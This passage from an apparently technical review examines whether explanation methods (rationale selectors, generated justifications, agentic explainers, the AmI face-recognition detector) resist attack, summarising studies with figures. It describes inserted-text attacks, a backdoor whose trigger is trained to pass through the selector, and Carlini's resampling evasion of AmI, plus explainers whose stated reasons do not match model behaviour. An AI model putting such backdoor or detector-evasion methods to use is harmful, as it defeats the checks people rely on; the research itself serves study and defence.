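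The protection failed on the hotel reviews. Chen and colleagues added sentences such as "My car is dirty" and found that VIB marked the adjective 98.5 percent of the time when it was "dirty" or "clean", and 50 percent of the time when it was "old" or "new". In the beer reviews, VIB marked "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5 percent of the time. The hotel selector had apparently learned that words about cleanliness matter, but not to check what they describe. The usual measure of leaked attack text would not have revealed much of this problem, because VIB marked on average just 18 percent of the added words in hotel reviews. Marking only "dirty" in a four-word sentence gives 25 percent, and that one word can be enough to change the prediction.

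The position of the added text also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the text came at the end of the paragraph and to 40.9 when it came at the beginning.

Training the selector to imitate human rationales made it more vulnerable to the attack. VIB trained this way lost 8.8 points on FEVER, compared with 5.2 without this training, and when the attack sentence came at the start, it selected that sentence 88 percent of the time. Annotators mark sentences that relate to the claim, so a selector trained to imitate them will also tend to pick an attack sentence written to look related.

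All these attacks were written without reference to the model under attack. Chen and colleagues left out attacks that use a network's weights to find damaging words, saying that these "would probably break all models". The experiment therefore tests distracting text but not adaptive attacks. The comparison with full-text models is also dated. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that classic edits, including added distractor sentences, barely affect Jev, a recent decision model. A selector can add little protection where the full-text model already ignores such sentences.

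### Training the selector to leave the attack out

In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) included attacks in the selector's training data. A program took the claim or question, replaced names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites, and inserted the result into the passage as a statement. For example, "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000" became "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998." Because the program had inserted the sentence, the researchers knew which words belonged to the attack, and they penalised the selector for keeping them.

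On FEVER and MultiRC, the trained selectors let through between 0.2 and 6 percent of the attack words. A selector trained only on human rationales, without attacks, let through between 60 and 92 percent of the attack words but less than 18 percent of the ordinary words. This gap is much what Chen and colleagues' results would suggest.

The trained selectors nearly restored the original scores. With BERT on FEVER, an ordinary full-text model was 78.9 percent accurate under attack, compared with 87.7 percent for a predictor using a trained selector. But most of that gain came from seeing the attack in training, since a full-text model trained on the same attacked passages reached 84.8 percent. Across three datasets and two language models, predictors with trained selectors scored an average of 10.4 points higher under attack than full-text models not trained on attacks, but only 2.4 points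 higher than full-text models that were.

The trained selector also explains little. It kept at least 95 percent of the ordinary words in every test, so its "rationale" is the whole passage minus the suspicious sentence. A person could look at what the selector removed, which could be useful for the integrity claim, but the rationale reveals almost nothing about the reason for a prediction. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained selectors on attacks and human rationales together, the selectors kept only 14 to 24 percent of the ordinary words, but one still let through 32 percent of the attack words.

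The protection depends on how closely the test attacks resemble the training attacks. For FEVER and MultiRC, the same program produced both. For SQuAD, the test sentences followed the same recipe, but people had rewritten them to read naturally. The share of attack words that got through rose to 16 percent with one language model and 28 percent with the other. The rise may partly reflect the change of task, but the change in the attack was still mild. The abstract's figure of over 90 percent of attack words ignored is for attacks made by the program that also made the training examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues state that they had tried only one known type of attack and had not tested unknown types.

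Chen and colleagues found some evidence that training can carry over to a different kind of text. They inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training passages and trained VIB to leave them out. Under the stronger attack on FEVER, which was not part of its training, VIB then lost 0.6 points instead of 5.2, and it included the attack sentence about 9 percent of the time instead of 56. But the Wikipedia sentences and the sentence about Jason Bourne are all whole sentences inserted into passages where they don't belong, and the selector may have learned to detect that.

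An attacker can instead change words within the evidence. If the attacker replaces "appealing" in a beer review with a near-synonym that the predictor misreads, the selector can remove the new word only by removing the evidence too. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that extending their method to deleted or replaced words would take substantial work.

Results from other text models suggest that protection against one kind of change does not reliably predict protection against another. Li, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*, trained a classifier on texts with altered names, places and numbers, and on small disturbances to the numbers that represent each word. They then tested it with three automated attacks that replace words more freely. On 100 film reviews, accuracy fell from about 94 percent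 to between 22 and 38 percent. That was much better than the 1 to 9 percent of an ordinary BERT classifier under attack, but still too low to rely on. Their explainer marks words after the classification and does not limit what the classifier reads, so the experiment tests training on attacks in general.

Models that score texts, for example to rank search results, show a similar gap. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against word-level attacks did not reliably protect models against inserted content and sometimes made them more vulnerable to it. In one group of models, training on inserted content helped considerably against changed words. Protection against one attack can therefore carry over to another, but the only way to find out has been to test the model on the new attack.

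### A stable prediction with a different rationale

The experiments so far mainly measured whether the prediction was robust, meaning that the predicted class stays the same under attack. A rationale is robust if the selector still marks the same words of the original text and none of the added ones. The predictor then receives the same words as before, so the predicted class should stay the same unless the shift in the words' positions changes it. A robust prediction doesn't imply a robust rationale, since many different sets of words can lead to the same class.

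Zheng and colleagues had already found that harmless synonyms could alter the rationale while the prediction stayed put. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, looked for this effect on purpose. They assumed an attacker with access to the weights of both networks and searched for added words $a$ that do the following:

$$\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, D_h(h', h) - \beta\, D_y(\hat y', \hat y)\,\big]$$

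Here $h$ and $\hat y$ are the mask and the prediction for the original text, and $h'$ and $\hat y'$ are those for the text with the added words. $D_h$ measures how much the mask changes, $D_y$ measures how much the prediction changes, and $\beta$ sets the weight on keeping the prediction fixed. The average runs over all texts in a dataset, so the attacker needs only one set of words for all of them. In one version of the attack, the attacker tries to move the mask away from the words the selector originally chose. In the other, the attacker tries to make the selector mark only the added words.

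The researchers ran 200 tests on five selector designs, including Lei and colleagues' original. The five datasets contained film, beer and hotel reviews, claims and questions. They treated predictions as stable if accuracy changed by no more than five points, and compared rationales only for texts whose predicted class had not changed. All five designs were vulnerable, and after the attack the selectors tended to mark the added words, punctuation or passages about the wrong topic. For Lei and colleagues' design on beer reviews, 57 percent of the affected samples shifted towards commas, full stops and meaningless words. These selections resemble those of a leaking selector, and they fit Liu and colleagues' finding that selectors can create false links between punctuation and labels even from clean data.

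A comparison on beer reviews, using SPECTRA, shows that the two kinds of robustness can differ. The hand-written sentences that Chen and colleagues had used lowered accuracy from 91.1 to 76.9 percent. Among the reviews whose prediction held, the overlap between the rationale and human annotations fell only from 38.3 to 37.0 on a scale of 100. The new attack lowered accuracy only from 91.7 to 91.1 percent, so someone monitoring accuracy alone would have missed it, but it reduced the overlap from 38.6 to 26.9. The selector marked 51 percent of the words added by the new attack, compared with 15 percent for the hand-written sentences.

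Monitoring only the rationales would not be safe either. In Chen and colleagues' hotel experiment, the attack cut VIB's accuracy from 94.0 to 59.3 percent but lowered the overlap between its rationales and human annotations only from 23.5 to 22.6, since one extra marked word makes little difference to the overlap. A person who saw only the extracted words would take "dirty" for a fair reason to call the hotel unclean, and would need to see the full sentence to notice that it describes a car.

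Zhang, Kong and colleagues also tested whether making predictions more robust would make the rationales more stable. They trained Lei and colleagues' design on the altered film reviews and questions that Li and colleagues had produced, then attacked the rationales again. The training brought no significant improvement, and with small recurrent networks on film reviews, the attack damaged the rationales more than before. This is reasonable evidence that making predictions robust doesn't automatically protect the rationales. However, the training examples contained replaced words while the attack added new ones, so training on added words might have helped more. Replacing the recurrent networks with BERT, or training on human rationales, did not protect the rationales either, and generally made them more vulnerable.

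The attack adds up to 25 words in five groups, such as "yet coincidentally first as given", and anyone reading the full review would see that something was wrong. An attacker doesn't necessarily need the target selector's weights, since words found for one selector also disturbed others, with a slightly smaller effect. The attack mostly makes people distrust the selector's explanations and the predictions they accompany. A moderator who sees commas offered as the reason for a correct prediction may well reject it.

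Added text can also change written explanations. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. It padded one answer with fluent but redundant text and found that the models' explanations changed even when the verdict did not. Here a single model writes both the verdict and the explanation, so it reads the padding directly rather than through a selector.

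### An attack that includes the selector in its plan

*Backdooring Rationalization* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker more power than any of the earlier studies. The attacker controls training and plants a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the finished model return a chosen class whenever a particular word or phrase, the trigger, appears. This could happen to someone who downloads a ready-made model from a public platform. The setting differs from adding text to a finished model, but it shows what changes when an attacker takes the selector into account.

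On FEVER, with a short trigger and recurrent networks, two existing backdoor methods succeeded only 47 and 61 percent of the time. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the selector, which filtered out some of the triggers before they reached the predictor. Their own method trains the selector to include the trigger in the rationale, and places the trigger just before the genuine evidence. It succeeded every time without defences, and in 83 to nearly 100 percent of cases when four existing defences were applied one at a time.

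On clean text, the compromised model was almost as accurate as an untouched one, at 68.8 percent compared with 69.3. The overlap between its rationales and human annotations was also nearly the same, at about 42 out of 100. A careful reader might notice a stray trigger word among the marked words, but stray words would be common even in the untouched model because its overlap was so low.

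## A second network that writes the reason in a sentence

A selector can only highlight words in the input, so readers have to work out why those words matter. A written sentence can explain why, but it can also mention things that are not in the input.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early system of this kind for photographs of birds. An image classifier names the species, and a second network writes a sentence to justify the name. For example, it might write that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish such a *justification*, which relates visible evidence to the answer, from *introspection*, which describes how the classifier reached it. They chose justification because they thought it more useful to people who don't know how computer vision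 works. The sentences are therefore not meant to describe the classifier's reasoning, though a reader who sees the word "because" could easily assume they do.

### Rewarding a sentence for naming the species

The explainer receives the predicted species and 8,192 numbers that the classifier computed from the photograph just before its final decision. It then writes a sentence one word at a time. It learned from part of a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. Each photograph has five descriptions by people, who were describing the bird rather than explaining its classification. An explainer that only imitated them would therefore often write sentences too general to identify the species. For example, a large bird with a white neck and a black back could be a western grebe or a Laysan albatross.

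Hendricks and colleagues therefore added a reward for being specific. A separate network, the sentence classifier, reads only the sentence and guesses the species. Training lowers

$$L_{\mathrm{rel}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(C \mid \tilde w)\,\big]$$

where $L_{\mathrm{rel}}$ measures how poorly the explainer predicts the words of the human descriptions, $\tilde w$ is a sentence that the explainer has sampled, and $p(C \mid \tilde w)$ is the probability that the sentence classifier gives to the correct species $C$. Sampled sentences pose the same difficulty as the sampled masks of Lei and colleagues, and the same identity solves it.

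The sentence classifier recognised the species from 59 percent of the explainer's sentences, compared with 22 percent of unseen human descriptions. The reward may have worked too well, because the explainer, unlike the people who wrote the descriptions, receives the species as an input. It can earn the reward by mentioning what is typical of that species, whether or not the photograph shows it.

To see how much the label mattered, Hendricks and colleagues gave the explainer wrong labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a very colourful species, the explainer described "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head". The photograph still had some influence. Given the same wrong label for a yellow-orange Baltimore oriole, the explainer described the bird as red and yellow, which is close to its real colours.

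Two experienced bird watchers also ranked five versions of the system on 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system averaged 2.78. A network that received only the species name came second, at 2.92. It wrote the same sentence for every bird of a species, so it mentioned a red spot on the head of every downy woodpecker, including one that had none. A network that received only the photograph averaged 3.11. The experts were judging whether a sentence explained the species well, and a general description like a field guide entry can do that without describing the bird in the photograph.

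None of these tests depends on what the classifier used to make its prediction. If the classifier recognised western grebes by the water around them, the explainer would still receive the same label, could write the same sentence about the red eye, and would earn the same reward. The explainer shares the classifier's image features, but nothing in its training identifies which of them determined the prediction.

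### Checking the sentence against the photograph

In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) addressed the first of these problems, that the explainer mentions features that aren't in the photograph. The explainer now writes 100 candidate sentences for each photograph. A program extracts phrases such as "red beak" from them, and a network trained on other images finds the region that best matches each phrase. Another network, the critic, combines the phrases, regions and matching scores into one score for the sentence. After discarding clumsy sentences, the system keeps the one with the highest score.

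The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one by a person and one with altered details, such as a black head in place of a red one. If $S^+$ is the score of the true sentence and $S^-$ that of the altered one, the penalty is

$$\max\{0,\ S^- - S^+ + 1\}$$

so the true sentence has to win by at least one point. On 2,000 photographs, human annotators found every phrase correct in 62 percent of the sentences the critic chose, compared with 52 percent for the earlier system. (The running text of the paper has slightly lower figures, 60 and 51 percent.) The critic still makes mistakes of its own. In one photograph it accepted "red beak" for a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit.

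The critic checks that the sentence is true of the photograph. This gives some support to the prediction, because someone who knows that western grebes have red eyes, and sees a box drawn around a red eye, has a reason to accept the name. It gives no support to the claim that the classifier chose the name for that reason, because the critic never runs the classifier. If the classifier had relied on the water, the box around the eye would be in the same place.

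Even the support for correctness is limited. The critic picks the best of 100 sentences and does not reject predictions, so a misclassified bird also gets its best-fitting sentence. A low score might indicate a misclassification, but Hendricks and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Explaining before predicting

If the explanation is written first and the predictor reads nothing else, the explanation must at least influence the answer. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, tried this on natural language inference. The system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, one premise describes an adult holding a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and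 the human explanation is that the adult's hands aren't empty if they are holding a stick. Camburu and colleagues collected such explanations for an existing set of about 570,000 pairs.

Camburu and colleagues had good reason to want explanations, which are harder to guess than labels. Earlier researchers had found that a network could guess 67 percent of the labels from the hypothesis alone, because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" mostly appear in contradictions. When Camburu and colleagues trained networks on the hypothesis alone, the networks got 66 of 100 labels right but only about 7 of 100 explanations.

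In their first design, one network predicts the label and an added component then explains it. This system was 84.0 percent accurate, but only 35 percent of its explanations were correct in cases where it chose the right label. In the reverse design, *explain-then-predict*, the explainer reads the two sentences and writes an explanation, and a separately trained predictor reads only that explanation. Accuracy fell to 81.7 percent, but the share of correct explanations rose to 64 percent. Part of that rise came from adding an attention mechanism to the explainer. Without it, the share was 50 percent.

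Camburu and colleagues concluded that a correct label from explain-then-predict is more likely to rest on the right reasons. That seems fair as a comparison between the two designs, but explain-then-predict has the same weakness as a selector and its predictor, because the explainer processes the whole input and can compute a label before it generates the explanation.

The network that writes the explanation can also easily pass on the label through its wording. People tend to explain entailment with "X implies Y" and neutral pairs with "Just because X, doesn't mean Y". A network that read only the human explanations recovered the label 96.8 percent of the time. The design needs a strong link between explanation and label to work, but that link also allows a lot of leakage, because the form of a sentence can give away the label even if its content is wrong. Some of this probably happened,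 since the system got the label right considerably more often than the explanation.

The same explanation can also fit different answers. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" implies that a person is in the park and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A predictor that reads only the explanation can't determine whether the answer is implication or contradiction.

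### Searching for contradictory explanations

One way to test written explanations without knowing the true reason is to see whether they contradict each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, did this with the explain-then-predict system. They first trained a network to run the explainer backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis that might have produced it. The search then took four steps:

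1. Run the system on a pair of sentences and record its explanation.
2. Write contradictory versions of the explanation, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the template for another label. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each version to the backwards network, together with the original premise, to obtain a new hypothesis.
4. Run the system on the new hypothesis and check whether it produces one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

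One premise was about a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the system returned entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the shorter hypothesis "The guy is outside", it returned contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

Starting from 9,824 test pairs, the search found 1,044 contradictions, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues inspected 100 of these and judged 82 percent of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the 540 would be realistic, equal to 4.5 percent of the number of test pairs. The true number is probably higher, because contradictions in slightly different words did not count. The researchers had also searched for contradictions by hand three times and found none, so a person who tried out the explainer in the ordinary way could have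 concluded that it was consistent.

A contradiction between explanations shows that something is wrong, but not what. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about a picture of a dog. When asked whether there is an animal, it answers yes and explains that there is a dog. When asked whether there is a husky, it answers no and explains that there is no dog. The system may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second, in which case both explanations are faithful and the fault is in the system's vision. Alternatively, its decisions may be sound and at least one explanation invented.

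In the snowboarder example, the predictor's only input was the explanation, so the false statement about snowboarding did lead to the wrong label. We still don't know why the explainer produced that statement. Passing the test would not show that explanations are faithful either. The bird explainer could mention red eyes for every western grebe and never contradict itself, even if the classifier used only the water in the image.

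### Does the detour through a sentence resist attack?

An attacker who replaces a word in the premise has to change the explanation before the label can change, so the extra step might make small edits less likely to change the label. Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues tested this with newer language models in *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations* (2024). Two existing attack programs, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replaced words with close substitutes until the label changed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each system still classified correctly under the milder of two BERT-Attack settings and the looser of two TextFooler settings.

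| Attack | No explanation | Explainer built on BERT | Explainer built on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| TextFooler on the premise | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.7 |
| TextFooler on the hypothesis | 10.3 | 13.9 | 16.3 |
| BERT-Attack on the premise | 19.3 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| BERT-Attack on the hypothesis | 9.2 | 15.2 | 16.1 |

Sometimes generating an explanation does keep the label correct when the wording changes. When "A couple walks hand in hand" became "A pair walks hand in hand", the classifier without explanations no longer predicted that a couple was walking together, but the explain-then-predict system still gave the right label.

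Koulakos and colleagues regard the results as proof that explanations make the task more robust. The gains are consistent for the two explainers in the table, but they are small compared with the damage the attacks still do. With the best explainer, TextFooler's success rate on the hypothesis fell only from 88 to 81 percent. Two weaker explainers did slightly worse than the plain classifier when TextFooler attacked the premise. The plain classifier was built on BERT, and the study did not include a plain classifier built on RoBERTa, which is a stronger model. The BERT column is therefore the fairer comparison.

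The attack programs could query the whole system, but they were designed for ordinary classifiers. According to Koulakos and colleagues, phrases like "X is not necessarily Y" in the explanation push the predictor towards neutral, so an attacker who knew about the explanation might look for edits that produce such phrases.

### Testing each claim on the predictor itself

Language models now serve as explainers for many other kinds of model. Such an explainer often works as an agent: it chooses analysis tools, runs them on the predictor and turns their output into an answer for the user. The danger is that it will turn an unreliable tool output, or its own general knowledge, into a confident explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, try to prevent this with a method called FAX, which treats the agent's draft as a set of hypotheses and tests them by running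 the predictor. (XAI stands for explainable AI.)

The main example comes from Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The predictor is a network that plays the game, and a user wants to know why it has just made a stone pickaxe. The explaining agent drafts an answer using tools such as SHAP, which estimates how much each feature of the situation contributed to the choice. The draft includes the claim that the player made the pickaxe because it was prioritising iron.

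FAX first separates this claim from the rest of the draft and records where it came from. If the only support is a SHAP score or the language model's knowledge of the game, the claim needs a test. The agent then works out a testable consequence of the claim: if iron was the reason, removing iron from the scene should change the player's action. The agent makes that edit and runs the player on the altered scene. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the claim counts as refuted, and FAX drops or rewrites it in the final answer. If the action changes as expected, the claim counts as corroborated and may stay. If the test fails or its result is ambiguous, the claim is inconclusive, and FAX must omit it or express doubt about it. The agent can make up to three queries for each claim.

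The bird critic lacks this step. If someone covered the bird's red eye as a test, a classifier that relied on the water would fail because its prediction would stay the same.

To measure faithfulness, Kim and colleagues trained one player to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. Across 41 situations and questions, another language model read each explanation and made five predictions about what the player would do in an edited scene. The researchers then ran the player to see which predictions were right. A language model also rated the writing for fluency. The faithfulness and fluency scores both range from 0 to 1.

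| Explainer | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the analysis tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Agent with tools, no testing | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Agent that rereads and revises its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Fluency is clearly not evidence of faithfulness here. The fourth row matters most because it separates the effect of testing from the effect of rewriting. Asking the agent to reflect on its draft brought no real improvement. In a separate comparison from identical drafts, FAX scored higher than reflection in 34 of the 41 cases.

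Still, more than half of the predictions from FAX's explanations were wrong. Some of those errors may come from the language model that derived the predictions, since using a smaller one lowered FAX's score to 0.28, which was still the best of the methods tested with it. The score of 0.46 may also overstate the quality of the explanations, because FAX tests its claims by editing the scene and the benchmark scores explanations the same way. If an explanation includes "without iron, the player collects wood", the evaluator can copy a prediction that FAX has already checked. In a second set of tests, on tables of personal data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for predictions copied in this way, but they don't describe doing so for Crafter. They also acknowledge that no competing agent received the same number of extra queries without the claim-by-claim testing.

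The tests on tabular data show how easily such a score can mislead. The predictors estimated diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, and guessing would score about 0.5. A language model that had never queried the predictor scored 0.74, above FAX's 0.70, apparently by using general knowledge of what tends to go with diabetes or reoffending. Kim and colleagues then retrained each predictor without its most important feature, so that this knowledge would be misleading. FAX scored 0.71, while the language model fell to 0.60 or 0.68, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right.

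Corroborating a claim also has limits. If removing iron changes the action, the action depended on iron in that scene, but this doesn't show that the player was "prioritising" iron or would respond the same way elsewhere. A refutation can mislead too. If iron and a nearby diamond would each have been enough to prompt the pickaxe, removing only the iron changes nothing, although iron was one of the reasons. Kim and colleagues warn that "verified" does not mean globally correct. In software engineering terms, FAX is a form of testing, and it tests the predictor instead of the wording of the explanation.

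*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes ELIA, an application in which a language model explains charts about the inner workings of another language model. The system splits each explanation into claims and compares them with the data behind the chart. Between 87 and 100 percent of the claims passed, depending on the type of chart. This check can catch misread charts, but a claim can still pass when the chart misrepresents the model it describes.

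Access to the predictor seems to improve explanations more generally. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to explain their own answers to yes-or-no questions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Other models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer in a similar case, and they made 11 to 37 percent fewer errors when they saw its explanation. Explanations from an outside model that had given the same answer helped less, even when the outside model was stronger. This is one reason to give the explainer the predictor's activations rather than only its inputs and answers.

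However, between 5 and 15 percent of a model's own explanations misled every one of the predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women.

Querying the predictor does not protect against a false input either. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) falsified the demand readings sent to an agent controlling electricity generation. None of the language models explaining the agent's actions flagged the readings. The test was small, the false readings were only slightly too high, and the instructions asked the models to justify the actions, not to check the readings. But FAX would probably not have helped. If the agent raised generation because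 of a false reading, editing the reading would change the action, and FAX would mark the claim as corroborated.

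## An altered copy that must agree with a face recogniser

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) presents AmI, a method meant to detect falsified inputs to a face recognition network. AmI adds a second network, an altered copy of the first, which identifies the person again with more weight on the eyes, nose and mouth. The second network produces no written explanation. If the two networks return different people, AmI treats the photograph as an attack.

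In one of the paper's examples, an attacker has slightly altered a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher. The photograph looks the same, but VGG-Face, a widely used face recogniser, identifies it as the actor A.J. Buckley. Because Fisher's eyes, nose and mouth are almost unchanged, Tao and colleagues assumed that the wrong answer came from internal features that mean nothing to people. If those features had less influence, the answer should change, while an unaltered photograph should still be identified as Fisher.

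### Finding the neurons for a nose

A neuron is a unit of the network that computes a single number, its activation. The layers of VGG-Face have between 64 and 4,096 neurons each, and AmI needs the few that respond to a particular facial feature. To find the neurons that respond to the nose, Tao and colleagues edit a base photograph in two ways.

In *substitution*, they paste other people's noses onto the base face and record how much each activation changes. In *preservation*, they paste the base nose onto other people's faces and again compare the activations with those for the base photograph. A neuron qualifies if it changes more than the median for its layer in substitution and no more than the median in preservation:

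$$g = \{\,j : \Delta_j^{\mathrm{sub}} > \mathrm{median}\,\} \cap \{\,j : \Delta_j^{\mathrm{pres}} \le \mathrm{median}\,\}$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the size of the change in neuron $j$. Tao and colleagues call a qualifying neuron a *witness*. It responds when the nose changes and stays fairly steady when only the rest of the face changes. Using ten base photographs, they found fewer than 20 witnesses per layer for each feature.

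As a check, they trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses alone whether an image contained the feature. It was right for at least 93 percent of test images from the collection it was trained on, so the witnesses clearly carry information about noses and eyes. But pasting in a different nose is a large, visible change, and neither kind of editing tests whether a neuron that responds to such a change also responds to tiny pixel changes chosen by an attacker.

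### Strengthening some neurons and weakening the rest

The copy has the same weights as the original. The difference is that AmI rescales its activations, layer by layer, each time it processes a photograph. If $v$ is the activation of a witness, AmI replaces it with

$$v' = \left(\epsilon + 1 - e^{-(v - v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}\right) v$$

and if $v$ belongs to another neuron and exceeds $\mu$, the average witness activation in that layer, AmI replaces it with

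$$v' = e^{-(v-\mu)/(\alpha\sigma)}\, v$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witness activations, and the paper sets $\epsilon = 1.15$, $\beta = 60$ and $\alpha = 100$. A witness activation three standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 20 percent, and a non-witness activation three standard deviations above the average shrinks by about 3 percent. In some layers AmI also trims the edges off the grids of non-witness activations and stretches what remains back to full size.

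Tao and colleagues made 100 adversarial examples with each of seven attacks. Some attacks changed the whole image faintly, while others added a visible patch or a pair of patterned glasses. AmI detected 85 to 100 percent of the examples, depending on the attack, and 94 percent on average. It wrongly flagged 9.91 percent of genuine photographs, and 8.97 percent in a separate collection of celebrity faces. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, detected 55 percent of the examples, with a false alarm rate of 23.3 percent.

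A false-alarm rate near 10 percent is high for most uses. If 100 photographs in a batch of 100,000 were doctored, AmI would flag about 94 of them, along with about 9,900 genuine ones.

The results also raise doubts about whether AmI catches attacks through the facial features. When Tao and colleagues only strengthened the witnesses, AmI caught less than 20 percent of the patches and glasses. When they only weakened and trimmed the other neurons, it caught over 90 percent of the patches and over 70 percent of the glasses. Leaving out the witnesses for one feature, such as the nose, usually changed detection by less than five points, but it raised the false alarm rate to between 18 and 27 percent. A plausible reading is that the attacks fail because the copy's computation is disturbed, and that the witnesses mainly help the copy keep recognising genuine faces. Strengthening the same number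 of randomly chosen neurons would have tested this, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison.

### An attacker who tries again

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that it is not. Carlini's attack targeted only the original network. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, altered the photograph until the original network returned that identity with high confidence, and then ran AmI on the result, starting again if the two networks disagreed. The attack always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI therefore detected none of the resulting photographs, while it wrongly rejected 9.9 percent of genuine ones.

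No pixel changed by more than 0.01, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This limit is about a third of the usual one in such studies, which makes the attacker's task harder. Tao and colleagues had not published a threat model, so Carlini had to ask them what the limit was.

The figures of 94 percent and 0 percent are consistent. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of getting past AmI, a median of 25 attempts means $(1-p)^{25} \approx 0.5$, so $p$ is about 2.7 percent. AmI would then have rejected about 97 percent of single attempts, close to the 94 percent that Tao and colleagues reported. This is a rough estimate, since some photographs are probably easier to attack than others. Tao and colleagues counted how many attack images AmI caught, while Carlini counted how many photographs an attacker could eventually get through. Carlini's figure matters more for security, because an attacker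 with a copy of both networks can discard the failures in private and submit only the image that works.

Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence because each image was made without using AmI, but AmI's verdicts were used to decide which image to keep. Someone who could only submit photographs to a live system would typically be rejected many times before succeeding, and the operator might notice. The attacker also can't choose whom the recogniser identifies, so the attack suits someone who wants to avoid recognition but not someone who wants to unlock a particular person's phone. Carlini expected an attack designed for AmI to be much more efficient, but did not build one.

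Tao and colleagues could have anticipated the problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had advised anyone proposing a detector to show that an attacker who knows about it cannot evade it, and to report how many attacks it catches at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Tao and colleagues cited this paper and reported false alarms, but did not test an informed attacker. None of the three NeurIPS reviewers of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) asked for such a test in their published reviews, though one asked why strengthening the witnesses had failed against patches and glasses.

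### Does a different setting rescue AmI?

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) defended AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They reported that AmI's performance depends heavily on its settings and that, with different settings, it still detects Carlini's attack. Ma withdrew the paper nine days after posting it, but Ma and Ye (2025) published a longer version of the argument in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*.

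Ma and Ye ran the original code with $\beta = 60$, the published value, and got much lower detection rates than Tao and colleagues. They could match the published rates only by choosing a different $\beta$ for nearly every attack. Patches and glasses each have two rows, which differ in the wrong identity the attacker aimed for.

| Attack | Published rate | Rate at β = 60 | β that matches the published rate |
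|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first target | 0.97 | 0.19 | 8 |
| Patch, second target | 0.98 | 0.40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first target | 0.85 | 0.36 | 19 |
| Glasses, second target | 0.85 | 0.44 | 16.5 |
| One large step | 0.91 | 0.66 | 12 |
| Many small steps | 0.90 | 0.61 | 14 |

This is useful evidence that AmI is sensitive to $\beta$. Ma and Ye also infer that the published rates came from such tuning, but that is harder to establish. If detection rises steadily as $\beta$ falls, someone adjusting $\beta$ can match almost any rate in between, so an exact match is weak evidence of what Tao and colleagues did. According to their paper, they chose a single value using 100 genuine photographs. Differences in software could also explain part of the gap. Ma and Ye found that AmI's verdicts varied with the operating system and programming framework, although they had only three or four misrecognised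 images for each combination.

They then used Carlini's published code to make 6,705 attack images and ran AmI on them with $\beta = 60$ and with $\beta = 5$. AmI accepts an image when both networks return the same person.

| Original network | Altered copy | AmI's verdict | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Accept | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Wrong | Reject | 10 | 4,948 |
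| Wrong | Correct | Reject | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong person | Accept | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Different wrong person | Reject | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

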